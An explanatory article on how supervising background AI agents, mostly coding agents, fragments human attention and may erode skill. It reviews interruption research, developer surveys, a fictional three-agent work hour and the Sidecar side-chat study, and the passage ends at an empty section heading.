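# The Attention Costs of Running Background AI Agents, and the Evidence on Skill Loss from Automation

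## What is background agent work, and what is it said to cost?

A background agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its own while the person who assigned it does something else. The best-known examples write software. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot take a task described in ordinary language, read existing code, run commands, edit files and return the changes. Other agents research a question on the web or work through a stack of documents. A run may last two minutes or several hours, and a person can start a second agent while the first is still working. Sessions that one person runs at the same time, usually on different tasks, are called parallel sessions.

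People who work this way, and people who study them, worry that starting, checking and answering agents all day breaks up attention. They also worry that people who hand over the work will eventually lose the ability to do it.

In a chat with an AI assistant, the person types a question, reads the reply within seconds and decides what to type next. Each reply is usually short enough to check as it arrives, and the assistant does nothing between messages. With a background agent, the person first writes a brief that sets out what they want, what the agent must leave alone and how to tell when the job is finished. The person then turns to something else while the agent runs. The agent may stop partway to ask a question the brief left open or to get permission for a step that could do damage. At the end it delivers work to review, often much longer than a chat reply, and the reviewer may have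 seen little of how it was produced.

Many developers want agents to stop and check with them, even though the stops are a nuisance. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers also interrupted agents without being asked, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) and much less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). An agent that never asked would interrupt people less, but it would also work longer on a wrong assumption before anyone noticed.

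### An hour with three sessions

Ruth is a fictional developer at a company that sells booking software. She has three jobs for agents, A, B and C. She also has to write a two-page proposal for a meeting herself.

| Time | What happens | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ruth writes the brief for A: find out why the system counts some refunds twice. | |
| 9:06 | She starts A and writes the brief for B, an upgrade of the payment software. | Switch 1 |
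| 9:10 | She starts B and writes the brief for C, a set of tests for the calendar import. | Switch 2 |
| 9:14 | She starts C and opens her proposal. | Switch 3 |
| 9:19 | A asks whether partial refunds count. She stops in mid-sentence and answers. | Switch 4; question; proposal unfinished |
| 9:21 | She returns to the proposal. | Switch 5 |
| 9:27 | B asks permission to delete and reinstall some packages. She glances at the request and approves it. | Switch 6; approval; proposal unfinished |
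| 9:28 | She returns to the proposal. | Switch 7 |
| 9:33 | C delivers forty tests. She starts to read them. | Switch 8; review; proposal unfinished |
| 9:38 | Halfway through the tests, she sees that A wants permission to alter a database table. She cannot see why a refund fix needs that, reads A's log, refuses and writes a correction. | Switch 9; approval request; review of C unfinished |
| 9:45 | B has finished, but two checks fail. She reads the change and sends it back. | Switch 10; review |
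| 9:50 | She returns to C's tests, no longer knows which ones she has read, starts again and accepts them. | Switch 11 |
| 9:56 | She returns to the proposal. | Switch 12 |
| 10:00 | A and B are still running and the proposal is half written. | Three unfinished threads |

Ruth gets twenty minutes for her own work, split into four periods, the longest lasting six minutes. She also moves three other jobs forward, which she could not have done by hand in an hour. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the twelve switches disrupt her work, which the table doesn't show.

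Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a public log of his work with coding agents, described having six terminal windows open in November 2025, each with an agent applying the same instructions to a different project. In February 2026 he wrote that he had lost a whole feature. He knew he'd had it the day before but could not work out which of several branches, copies or cloud machines it was in. It turned up in an agent's session logs. A computer crash had wiped the working copy, so running parallel sessions was only part of the problem.

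### How common is it?

Wu and colleagues open by reporting that agent use among developers rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026. Both figures come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which first compared them in *Agents on a leash* (2026). The second figure comes from a survey of 1,100 people in late April. Most of the growth was in daily use, which rose from 14% to 37%.

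Later surveys found higher use of coding agents. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, and its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from October, reports that 66% of developers who use AI, rather than of all developers, use coding agents.

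Some of the gap between 59% and 90% arises because the surveys counted different people. Stack Overflow's April respondents included students, academic researchers and executives, while JetBrains counted only people who program as part of their job and reweighted its sample to match the world's developers. JetBrains also sells coding agents. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey choose to take part, mostly after seeing it on the site, and that the wording of the main question on AI use changed in 2026. It seems safe to say that most working programmers now use an agent every week, but I would not rely on any of the exact percentages.

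None of these surveys measures background work separately, so a developer who watches every step of a run still counts as an agent user. In the April poll, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 69% worked with a single agent, so people with mornings like Ruth's must be much rarer than the headline figures suggest.

There is less data on agent use outside software. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) draws on a survey of 20,000 workers in ten countries, all of whom already used AI. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, classed 16% of them as "Frontier Professionals", who use agents for multi-step work, build systems of several agents, and have other habits such as setting shared AI standards with colleagues. The 16% therefore excludes people who only occasionally hand a task to an agent.

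Surveys of the whole workforce cover AI of any kind, so they give only an upper limit on agent use. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported a national tracker's estimate that 45.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, and that it accounted for 6.3% of all working hours. A study with a stricter test, described in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026), estimated that 28% of US employees used AI weekly. If 16% of the tracker's AI users were advanced agent users, as in Microsoft's sample, they would make up about 7% of American workers. This estimate combines two quite different samples and gives an order of magnitude at best. Most of the direct evidence on background agents comes from programmers because programmers adopted them first.

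### Supervising a machine

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* quotes the site's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, as saying that with AI "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents". The older and more exact engineering term for this job is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and steps in, but does not operate it directly. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea for systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, and divided the work into five stages. The supervisor plans what the machine should do, teaches it by turning the plan into commands, monitors the run, intervenes when something goes wrong and learns from the result. After intervening, the supervisor may return to teaching, and they use what they learned in the next plan.

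Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, asked how well this fits coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on tasks of their own for about 40 minutes, thinking aloud, and then had each of them draw a diagram of how they supervise. From the diagrams and recordings the researchers built a framework of seven stages:

- Plan: the developer writes down goals, limits and tests of success. Because an agent can act on ordinary language, the plan is already the instruction, and Sheridan's first round of teaching disappears into it.
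- Monitor: the developer follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes during the run.
- Wait: the developer leaves the agent running and does something else.
- Review: the developer checks the finished work against what they wanted. Sheridan counted this as part of monitoring, but the participants treated it as a job of its own.
- Teach: the developer sends corrections after a review, and the agent runs again.
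- Manual Fix: the developer makes the correction by hand, usually because that is quicker, and then reviews again.
- Update Assets: the developer records lessons in files that the agent will read next time. This stage is optional and takes the place of Sheridan's Learn.

The split between Monitor and Wait distinguishes background work. Sheridan's supervisor watches the process, but these developers often did not, and they drew the distinction themselves. One used the time to plan and brief the next task, while another did other work or watched YouTube. People also switched between monitoring and waiting within one run, reading for a while, leaving, and stopping the agent if something looked badly wrong when they returned. Ruth's work on her proposal is a Wait activity, and so is her review of C in relation to A.

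Park and colleagues then applied the framework to Reddit discussions. In the first 30 threads they coded, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, including 366 coded as Review, 73 as Monitor and 74 as Wait. These counts reflect what developers write about, in threads the researchers chose because they were rich in such material, and don't measure how developers spend their time. The framework is also limited because the researchers showed participants Sheridan's five stages before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew, and because a 40-minute task can't include a run of several hours. It still works well as a vocabulary for describing where a person's effort goes.

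### Rating mental effort

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it, but they sometimes infer it from performance, such as how much worse a person does on a second task done at the same time, or from bodily signals such as pupil size. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, a person rates six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how poorly they think they performed, effort and frustration.

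The simpler way to turn the six ratings into a score is to average them. The original method weights them first. The person compares all fifteen possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5, and the score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Suppose Ruth rates her hour at 80 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 85 for time pressure, 40 for poor performance, 70 for effort and 60 for frustration. The plain average is about 57. If she picks time pressure five times, mental demand four times, effort three times, frustration twice, performance once and physical demand never, the weighted score is about 74. Because the same ratings can produce different scores, scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same method.

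A single rating on the index at ten o'clock also would not show whether Ruth's load came from the reviews themselves or from switching between them. Many surveys of agent users do not use the index. Wu and colleagues, for example, wrote their own questions about mental demand, which they describe as exploratory measures and not validated scales.

### Three words for lost skill

Writers on automation use several terms for the second worry, often loosely. Skill decay, also called skill atrophy, is the loss of a skill through disuse. A pilot who used to land by hand every week but now leaves most landings to the autopilot may find manual landings harder. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. A graduate who passes every bug to an agent from the start of their first job may never learn to trace a fault through a program. Deskilling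 is the general term for any fall in human skill after work passes to machines, including both decay and never-skilling. A translation office has deskilled if its veterans have become slow at translating from scratch and its recruits have never done it.

Skill decay and never-skilling require different evidence. To show skill decay, a researcher has to test the same people before and after automation, or compare them with similar people who kept practicing. To show never-skilling, a researcher has to follow learners with and without the machine, then test both groups without it. The remedies also differ, because a refresher course assumes that people once had the skill.

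Some developers already act as if the worry were justified. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. This may reflect concern or curiosity, but it doesn't show whether anyone's skill has fallen.

### A cost now and a cost later

Background agents are said to strain attention during the working day. Gergely Orosz, in *New trend*, an early account of programmers running several agents, pointed out that many engineers do their best work in long unbroken stretches and need time to get back into it after an interruption. The programmer Armin Ronacher told Orosz that he had cut back on parallel agents because "it's only so much my mind can review!" If agents do strain attention, the effects should appear within hours, as slower returns to work, missed errors and higher ratings of mental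 load, and should ease when the agents are off. Agents are also said to erode skill over months or years. That loss could stay hidden for as long as the agents do well, and would appear when someone had to work alone or catch a serious mistake.

Either claim could be true without the other. Someone who calmly runs one agent at a time may still forget how to do the work, while an experienced worker with eight sessions open may be mentally worn out by noon but lose no skill.

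Skill loss could also make the attention cost worse. At 9:38 Ruth has to decide whether a refund fix needs a change to the database. If she knows the payment code well, she can refuse in seconds and return to C's tests without losing her place. If she has not worked in that code for a year, she must either read the log, look up the table and perhaps ask another agent while the other sessions wait, or approve the request without knowing whether the change is needed. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. A less skilled supervisor takes longer over each check or catches fewer problems, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away the practice such checks depend on.

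This argument assumes that judging work takes the same skill as doing it, which is only partly true. Many good editors could not have written the books they improve, and a developer who reviews code all day is still practicing some skills. If reviewers' knowledge comes mainly from having done the work by hand, each year of delegation would make agents' interruptions harder to handle the next year. Skill loss and the demands on attention would stay largely separate problems if reviewing itself maintains that knowledge.

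## What does it cost to leave a task unfinished and come back to it?

Psychologists were studying interruptions long before AI agents existed, and they have found two separate problems. When Ruth leaves her proposal to answer an agent's question, she has to find her place again when she returns. While answering, she may also still be thinking about the proposal and give a worse answer.

### How people lose their place

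*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) proposed an influential explanation of the first cost, the memory-for-goals model. A goal here is a mental note of something a person means to do, such as "explain the refund figures next". Altmann and Trafton argued that people keep goals in ordinary memory, where they fade, and that the most active goal at any moment directs what a person does. Earlier theories treated goals as if the mind kept them in a stack, with the latest unfinished one always ready on top.

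A goal's activation, m, depends on how often the person has called it to mind and how long ago they formed it:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called up the goal and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. Someone who concentrates on a goal can call it up about ten times a second, so n grows quickly. When they turn to something else, n stops growing but T keeps increasing.

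Suppose Ruth spends two seconds fixing the next point of her proposal in mind before an agent's question interrupts her. At that moment n is 20, T is 2 and the activation is about 2.6. It falls to about 1.3 after half a minute away and about 0.9 after a full minute, so most of the loss comes early. The formula is a simplification that works for up to a few tens of seconds, so it doesn't apply to a two-hour absence.

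The old goal's fading matters more because Ruth forms competing goals while she answers the agent. If she spent two seconds on a new goal and returned to her proposal three seconds later, the new goal's activation would be about 2.2, well above the proposal goal's 1.3, and she would still be thinking about refunds. Altmann and Trafton call the activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. Ruth can't avoid interference by concentrating harder on every goal, because a goal she has strengthened competes more strongly once she has moved on.

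To bring back the old goal, Ruth needs a cue that she noticed together with the goal before she left and notices again when she returns. The cue works better if it reminds her of few other goals. A half-typed sentence meets these conditions. When Ruth went back to C's forty tests at 9:50, she had no such cue, because the tests looked much alike and nothing marked where she had stopped.

Resumption lag is the time between returning to an interrupted task and taking the first useful step on it. In the model, the person spends this time finding a cue and bringing the old goal back to mind over competing goals or, if that fails, working out what to do from scratch. The lag should therefore grow with time away, quickly at first and then more slowly. It should be shorter when good cues are available or when the person had a moment to prepare.

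### What the laboratory found

In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) had 96 students plan tank missions in a computer game with limited fuel and munitions. Ten times in each 20-minute block, the computer replaced the game with a radar task for 30 to 45 seconds. The students took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first click after returning, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary clicks. The computer had made returning harder by moving the cursor and deactivating the window they had been using, which removed two possible reminders of where they were. On the other hand, any click in the game counted as a resumption, sensible or not.

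The same students got between two and eight seconds' warning of each interruption. During the warning, half could still see the game and half saw a blank screen. If people use that time to link their goal to something on the screen, those who could see the game should resume it faster. They were clearly faster only with the eight-second warning, and even then the gap seemed to come from the blank-screen group slowing down. When Altmann and Trafton pooled all four experiments, the effect of seeing the game fell just short of statistical significance. These results are fairly weak support for the part of the model that deals with cues.

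The evidence for preparation is a little better. In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) gave eight people an eight-second warning before each interruption and nine people none, and asked them all to think aloud. Those with a warning prepared for their return on an average of 13.5 of 30 occasions, compared with 3.1 for the others, without being told to. They mostly told themselves what to do next, and less often rehearsed what they had just been doing. They also resumed faster in the first session, though the eight-second warning saved only about four seconds. By the third session the people without a warning had caught up, which suggests that practice reduces the delay.

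*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested how much the length of an interruption matters. Students programmed a simulated video recorder and were interrupted to follow a moving target. In a first experiment, twelve students took about 1.5 seconds to resume, compared with 0.9 seconds between clicks when they worked undisturbed. A second experiment used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. The fitted curve gives a lag of about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.5 after 13 seconds and 1.8 after 58. It began to flatten somewhere around 15 to 25 seconds, much as the model predicts. Wrong first steps also rose from 2% after the shortest interruption to 10% after the longest.

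This pattern may explain why some earlier experiments found that the length of an interruption made no difference. They compared half-minute interruptions with longer ones, and most of the fading had already happened within the first half minute. What people do during the interruption also matters. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people working on a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi took longer to retrieve a goal after a more complex interruption. Monk and colleagues found the same after more demanding interruptions, presumably because a demanding task leaves no room to keep the old goal in mind.

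These delays are all short. If each of Ruth's twelve switches took two extra seconds, she would lose less than half a minute in the hour. But a student programming a video recorder only has to remember which button comes next, and has the instructions on a card beside the screen, whereas a programmer may have to rebuild an understanding of how several files work together.

Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber's *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks* (2011) analyzed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers and surveyed 414 more. Programmers interrupted while editing a piece of code resumed editing within a minute only 10% of the time. They started editing without first looking at other places in the code in only 7% of sessions. Parnin later put the typical delay before the first edit at 10 to 15 minutes. That is hundreds of times the lag measured in laboratory studies, but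 it isn't all wasted, because programmers read code before changing it even when nobody has interrupted them. Editor recordings can't show whether they are reading to remember or to plan. The recordings also don't reliably show why someone stopped, so a return from lunch may look the same as a return from a colleague's question.

### Thoughts that stay with the last task

The management researcher Sophie Leroy studied the second cost, which falls on the task a person turns to. She coined the term "attention residue" for thoughts about an earlier task that persist and impair work on the next one. Leroy (2009) reported two experiments in *Why is it so hard to do my work?*, and Jarrett (2009) describes them in some detail in *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work*.

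In the first experiment, 84 undergraduates worked on a word task and then appraised the résumés of job candidates. Some were given a version of the word task that was impossible to finish. Leroy put half of the students under time pressure by telling them that other people had struggled to succeed in the five minutes allowed. Between the two tasks, the students had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Some of the words came from the word task, and unusually fast answers to those suggested that a student was still thinking about it. The second experiment, with 78 undergraduates, measured how well they appraised the résumés.

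Students who had finished the word task showed less residue and appraised the résumés better only if they had worked under time pressure. Popular accounts often leave out this condition and reduce the study to the advice to finish one thing before starting another. Leroy attributes the benefit to the sense of closure people get from finishing under time pressure, and the students who had done so were also the most confident that they had completed the task. Each student switched only once, between two short exercises, so the experiments can't show whether residue builds up over a day with dozens of switches.

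Expecting time pressure on return to a task has the opposite effect. *Tasks Interrupted* (2018), by Leroy and Theresa Glomb, reports four studies of people who had to leave one task for another. Those who expected to be short of time when they returned found it harder to concentrate on the interrupting task and did worse at it. Leroy and Glomb then asked people to take a moment before switching to think about where they were and plan their return. This "ready-to-resume" plan reduced the residue, and performance on the interrupting task no longer suffered. For Ruth, who has a meeting coming up and a half-written proposal, the work most likely to suffer may therefore be her judgment of B's request to delete and reinstall packages.

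In *Consider it done!* (2011), E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister found something similar with goals from people's own lives. People reminded of their unmet goals had more intrusive thoughts while reading an unrelated text and did worse on an unrelated anagram task. Making a specific plan to meet the goal removed these effects, even without any progress on the goal. Planning worked best for those most serious about their plans.

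### Do unfinished tasks stick in the memory?

Writers on productivity often explain these findings with the Zeigarnik effect, the claim that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. Bluma Zeigarnik reported it in 1927 after giving people about twenty small tasks and interrupting half of them. A year later Maria Ovsiankina reported a different effect, that people tend to return to an interrupted task unprompted when they get the chance.

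*Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) combined the results of 59 publications on the two effects and found no general memory advantage for unfinished tasks. Across 38 publications, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every finished one. The same ratio was 1.61 in Zeigarnik's own data, and she had published a higher figure of 1.90.

Part of the difference between those last two figures arises because Zeigarnik calculated a ratio for each person and then averaged the ratios. Suppose one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four finished ones, and another recalls four interrupted and eight finished. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Together they recalled twelve of each kind, so averaging the counts first gives a ratio of 1.

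The Ovsiankina effect held up better. Across 21 publications, people resumed interrupted tasks about 67% of the time. In the largest study, 875 people playing a puzzle game online saw a message that there was a network problem and they should wait a minute. About 74% dismissed the message and continued playing. Ghibellini and Meier compare the 67% with a chance rate of 50%, but that baseline seems too simple, because someone alone in a room with a half-finished puzzle may pick it up out of boredom. They also warn that the studies measured resumption in such different ways that the 67% is only a rough guide. One study found that people resumed less often when they knew they would be paid for taking part, so the urge to resume may be weaker in ordinary paid work.

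The failure of the Zeigarnik effect doesn't refute attention residue, because Zeigarnik's method tests which tasks people can list afterwards, while Leroy tested whether an earlier task disturbs the next one. The failure does rule out the idea that people reliably keep track of what they leave unfinished. Someone can be uneasy all morning about an unfinished proposal and still have no idea how the next sentence was going to go. A general worry and an exact next step are different things to remember, which would explain how memory for a task can fade while thoughts about it persist, but none of these experiments measured both in the same people.

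### The famous 23 minutes

The common claim that people need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to refocus after an interruption spread through interviews with Gloria Mark, who studies attention at the University of California, Irvine. In a 2008 interview with *Fast Company*, she gave the number as the average time people take to get back to an interrupted task. Many writers attribute it to an experiment she published that year, but the experiment doesn't contain it.

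That experiment appears in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, by Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke (2008). They asked 48 people to answer a set of office emails, and interrupted some of them with questions by phone and instant message. People who weren't interrupted took just under 23 minutes. The interrupted groups took between 20 and 21 minutes, not counting the time spent on the interruptions. They wrote shorter emails but made no more errors. They also reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

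This result is compatible with the laboratory delays. People can be slow for a few seconds after each interruption and then hurry to make up the time, so the total time for the task wouldn't show the delay. They do feel the effort of hurrying, however. The session lasted only about twenty minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether anybody could keep up that pace for a working day, or what would happen to the quality of their work if they tried.

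The closest match to the famous number comes from fieldwork that Mark's team reported in 2005. They timed the activities of 24 office workers and found that people who returned to an interrupted project on the same day did so after about 25 minutes on average, usually after working on at least two other things. The figure measures how long people stayed away from the project, and they spent most of that time on other work. Ruth, for example, left her proposal at 9:33 and returned to it at 9:56. In those 23 minutes she reviewed tests, refused a database change and sent B's work back. The gap doesn't include the time she then needed to get back into her argument, which could have been ten seconds or ten minutes.

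### Choosing the moment

Interruptions are less disruptive when they arrive between pieces of work. Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey used pupil size to track mental load during computer tasks, and found that the load drops between steps and drops further after a larger piece of work. In *Effects of intelligent notification management on users and their tasks* (2008), they tested software that held notifications until it detected such a break. People were less frustrated and reacted to the notifications faster than when they were delivered immediately. One explanation, from the memory-for-goals model, is that someone who has just finished a paragraph has fewer unfinished goals to forget.

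People look for such moments on their own when they can. Trafton and colleagues cite office studies in which workers strongly tended to reach a logical stopping point before dealing with an interruption. At 9:19 Ruth stopped in mid-sentence to answer A. If she had finished the sentence, or better, the paragraph, she would have had less to reconstruct at 9:21, but A would have waited a minute or two longer.

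Another approach is to deliver interruptions in batches. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz and colleagues assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who received their notifications in three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who received them as usual. People who got no notifications gained few of these benefits and were more anxious about missing something. The participants rated themselves and knew which schedule they had, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement.

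An agent's question is harder to delay than a phone notification. Most phone notifications can wait until lunch with little harm, but an agent that needs an answer may sit idle until it gets one. The time a person takes to recover after each answer also helps determine how many agents they can supervise. Delaying reports of finished work seems safer, since the work is already done.

### A task that moves on while the person is away

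In the experiments by Altmann, Trafton and Monk, the tank game reappeared just as the students had left it, apart from the cursor and the active window. An agent, however, may have edited several files while the user was away, so remembering the old state is only partly useful and could mislead. Ratwani and Trafton (2008) recorded eye movements and found that people returned very close to the spot where they had stopped, guided by their memory of where things were. If an agent has moved or rewritten the material, the same habit could take a reviewer to the wrong place.

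Agents keep logs, which Ruth's proposal does not, but in the memory-for-goals model a cue works only if the person noticed it together with the goal before leaving. Ruth has never seen the lines an agent wrote while she was away, so they can't work as cues. They can help her work out what happened, as Willison's session logs helped him find his lost feature, but reading them takes longer than remembering. Under the model, the brief she wrote at the start is a better cue because she had the goal in mind when she wrote it. Showing her the brief before the log would be consistent with the model, as would showing her a note she had written about what she planned to check.

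Many agent runs also last far longer than a minute, and Monk and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about interruptions longer than that. If their curve continued to flatten, a person who returned after an hour would need little more time to recall the next step than one who returned after a minute. Understanding what the agent had done could still take longer, because a longer run usually produces more to read.

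It is also unclear whether a task counts as unfinished in Leroy's sense while an agent is working on it. Masicampo and Baumeister's participants stopped dwelling on their goals once they had a plan they took seriously, and a capable agent already at work might have the same effect. But an agent may ask a question at any moment, and a person who expects one may stay alert for it. If both effects occur, people would probably think less about agents they trust to finish alone than about agents that often get stuck.

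## What happens to people's attention while agents run?

In the laboratory studies of interruption, the first task usually paused until people returned to it. Two papers from autumn 2026 examine what people do when an agent continues the task without them. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies people waiting for a single agent, and *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who run several at once. Each team interviewed regular users, built an interface to address the problems they described, and tested it with 16 people.

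### Too long to watch, too short to leave

A micro-wait is an agent run of unpredictable length, too long to watch and too short for other deep work. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about these waits. Four were software engineers, four worked in design and four were researchers. Together they used coding agents, research agents and tools that generate images and video. The interviewers had each person go through their last two or three waits in detail, which makes it harder to give a flattering answer than asking what they typically do while an agent works.

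The interviewees couldn't tell how long a run would take. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, found a similar spread in logs of real coding sessions: half of agents' responses took 38 seconds or less, but one in ten took more than 6.4 minutes and one in a hundred more than 44 minutes. A long wait therefore doesn't mean the agent is nearly done, since one in ten of the responses still going after 6.4 minutes will go on past 44. Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict the length of each wait from its first moments, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to be too long.

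Ten of Pu's twelve interviewees often watched the agent, hoping to catch a mistake early. This sometimes worked. One person saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. Mostly, though, they couldn't follow the reasoning trace, the running record of what an agent is doing and why, and felt they were wasting their time. Speed is part of the problem. Figures that Long and colleagues take from the *TraceLab* logs imply that coding agents write about six to nine times as fast as an adult reads. One of Pu's interviewees even missed the end of runs while watching for it, and said this happened "all the time". *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and Dizon, 2026), a small study, found that engineers became less mentally engaged as an agent's task went on.

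Other developers rarely watch an agent in real time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. These developers relied on reviewing the finished work, and some checked on a run only when it was taking unusually long. The researchers suspect they watched so little because they had cut their work into small pieces, which made each run quick and fairly simple. They may also have had less to gain from watching, because some found that an agent corrected mid-run did not reliably get back on track, and that it was easier to stop it and start again with a better prompt. Pu's group was more mixed and included people who generate videos, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study recorded what anyone looked at during an ordinary working day, so how much people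 actually watch is still uncertain.

Most of Pu's interviewees also turned to something else while the agent ran, at least some of the time. Eleven switched to another work task, and seven drifted to their phones or social media. They described the result as neither work nor rest. One person's worst case was opening Twitter and spending more time there than they had meant to. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one interviewee likewise mentioned scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

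People who stayed on the page complained instead that they thought of questions and next steps while the agent worked but had nowhere to put them. If they opened a second chat, they lost sight of the run, and the new chat contained nothing about what the first agent had done. Some started another agent run just to gather the same background again.

### Two things to keep track of

When someone interrupts one ordinary task with another, they mainly lose the time it takes to get back into the first, called the resumption lag. Pu and colleagues argue that leaving an agent running is different because it may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. Someone who turns to their email during a run has to keep track of the agent while they write, and remember their place in the email while they check on the agent. If the agent is still working, they have gained almost nothing by checking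 and will soon have to check again.

Six of the 16 people in Pu's later experiment described this second interruption, in which they had to drop a side task because the agent had stalled or needed an answer. One of them said "your vigilance is everywhere". In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the software engineer Addy Osmani similarly attributes much of the tiredness of running several agents to "background vigilance", the knowledge that something may be going wrong in a thread he has not checked for twenty minutes. These are personal descriptions, and neither Pu's team nor Long's measured vigilance directly.

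A reliable alert would relieve people of some of this. Tools that spend a long and fairly predictable time on web research already invite users to leave and notify them at the end. Alerts work less well for a run that may last half a minute, because the person has barely started something else when the alert arrives. An alert still interrupts whatever people have turned to and may leave attention residue, but they don't have to keep checking the run.

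### A side chat for the wait

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar to try to make it worthwhile for people to stay while an agent runs. Sidecar is a second chat beside the main agent in the same browser tab, and it can read the agent's conversation, its reasoning trace and the code it is writing. A person can use it to ask questions about the run or draft the next instruction. Sidecar cannot change the work, and nothing goes to the main agent until the person sends it.

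Sidecar lists two kinds of short suggestion below the chat. The first kind is decisions the agent made because the prompt left them open. For example, if someone asks for a tool to organize a potluck, Sidecar may show the formula the agent picked for how many dishes the guests need. The second kind is directions the person might want to explore, such as adding a warning about allergies. An early design showed these suggestions on large cards that appeared during waits and then vanished, but the team found that the cards grabbed too much attention. The interviewees had also been wary of this, and one expected to react with "don't tell me what to do" if the advice was prominent.

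The 16 participants came from a large technology company and used agents regularly. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and a similar one without it, in varied order, spending about 15 minutes on each task. The researchers encouraged them to spend the waits as they normally would. Software logged 119 waits, with a median length of 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it.

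Without Sidecar, people spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs and left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits. With it, they spent 13% of the time in other tabs and left in 7 of 63 waits. Without Sidecar, one person texted a partner, shopped for a gift, checked work messages, caught up on email and reviewed a calendar. Ten of the sixteen participants said they were not quite happy with how they had used those waits.

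People also felt less distracted with Sidecar. When asked whether their attention had drifted from the task, they gave a median answer of 3 out of 7 with Sidecar and 6 without it. They felt that they made more progress during the waits (5 compared with 2) and were more involved in what the AI was doing (5 compared with 3.5).

Mental demand doubled with Sidecar, from 2.5 to 5. Some increase is unsurprising, since Sidecar gives people something to think about when they might otherwise be doing something unrelated. Participants welcomed the extra thinking about their own task. They were less keen on working out what a suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's current work, especially when the suggestion was about something several steps ahead. One person was following up a suggestion when Sidecar began to produce the next one, and felt caught in a loop. Participants were still learning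 the tool, so the demand might fall with practice.

The evidence that Sidecar helped people follow the agent is weaker. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent rose from 4.5 to 5, and their ratings of how far they noticed choices they had not asked for rose from 5 to 6, but neither change was statistically significant. Still, six people said they discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was working. One realized the agent was building a game they didn't want and stepped in before it finished.

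The browser log overstates how closely people attended to the agent, because it counts time spent reading Sidecar as time on the agent's tab. Many participants said they looked more at Sidecar than at the code in the main chat. The 35% figure leaves out the use of phones and of programs outside the browser. One participant stayed on the tab and used a phone so that the agent would remain in view.

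People left the tab much more often when making videos than when building web tools. The video screen showed little more than a spinner until the finished clip appeared, whereas people building web tools could already watch the code accumulate. Part of Sidecar's effect may therefore come from giving people something to look at, and the effect could be smaller for agents whose work is already visible.

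The experiment also does not show whether filling waits is a good idea over a whole day. Pu and colleagues cite research in which people spent about 60% of their everyday waiting time on leisure, and other work suggesting that short breaks help sustain attention. If a minute of online shopping gives someone a rest, Sidecar takes that rest away, and an hour in a laboratory is too short to show the harm. Five participants said novelty had contributed to their engagement. The researchers did not grade the videos or web tools, so it is unknown whether the people who stayed on the task produced better ones.

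### Filling the wait with more agents

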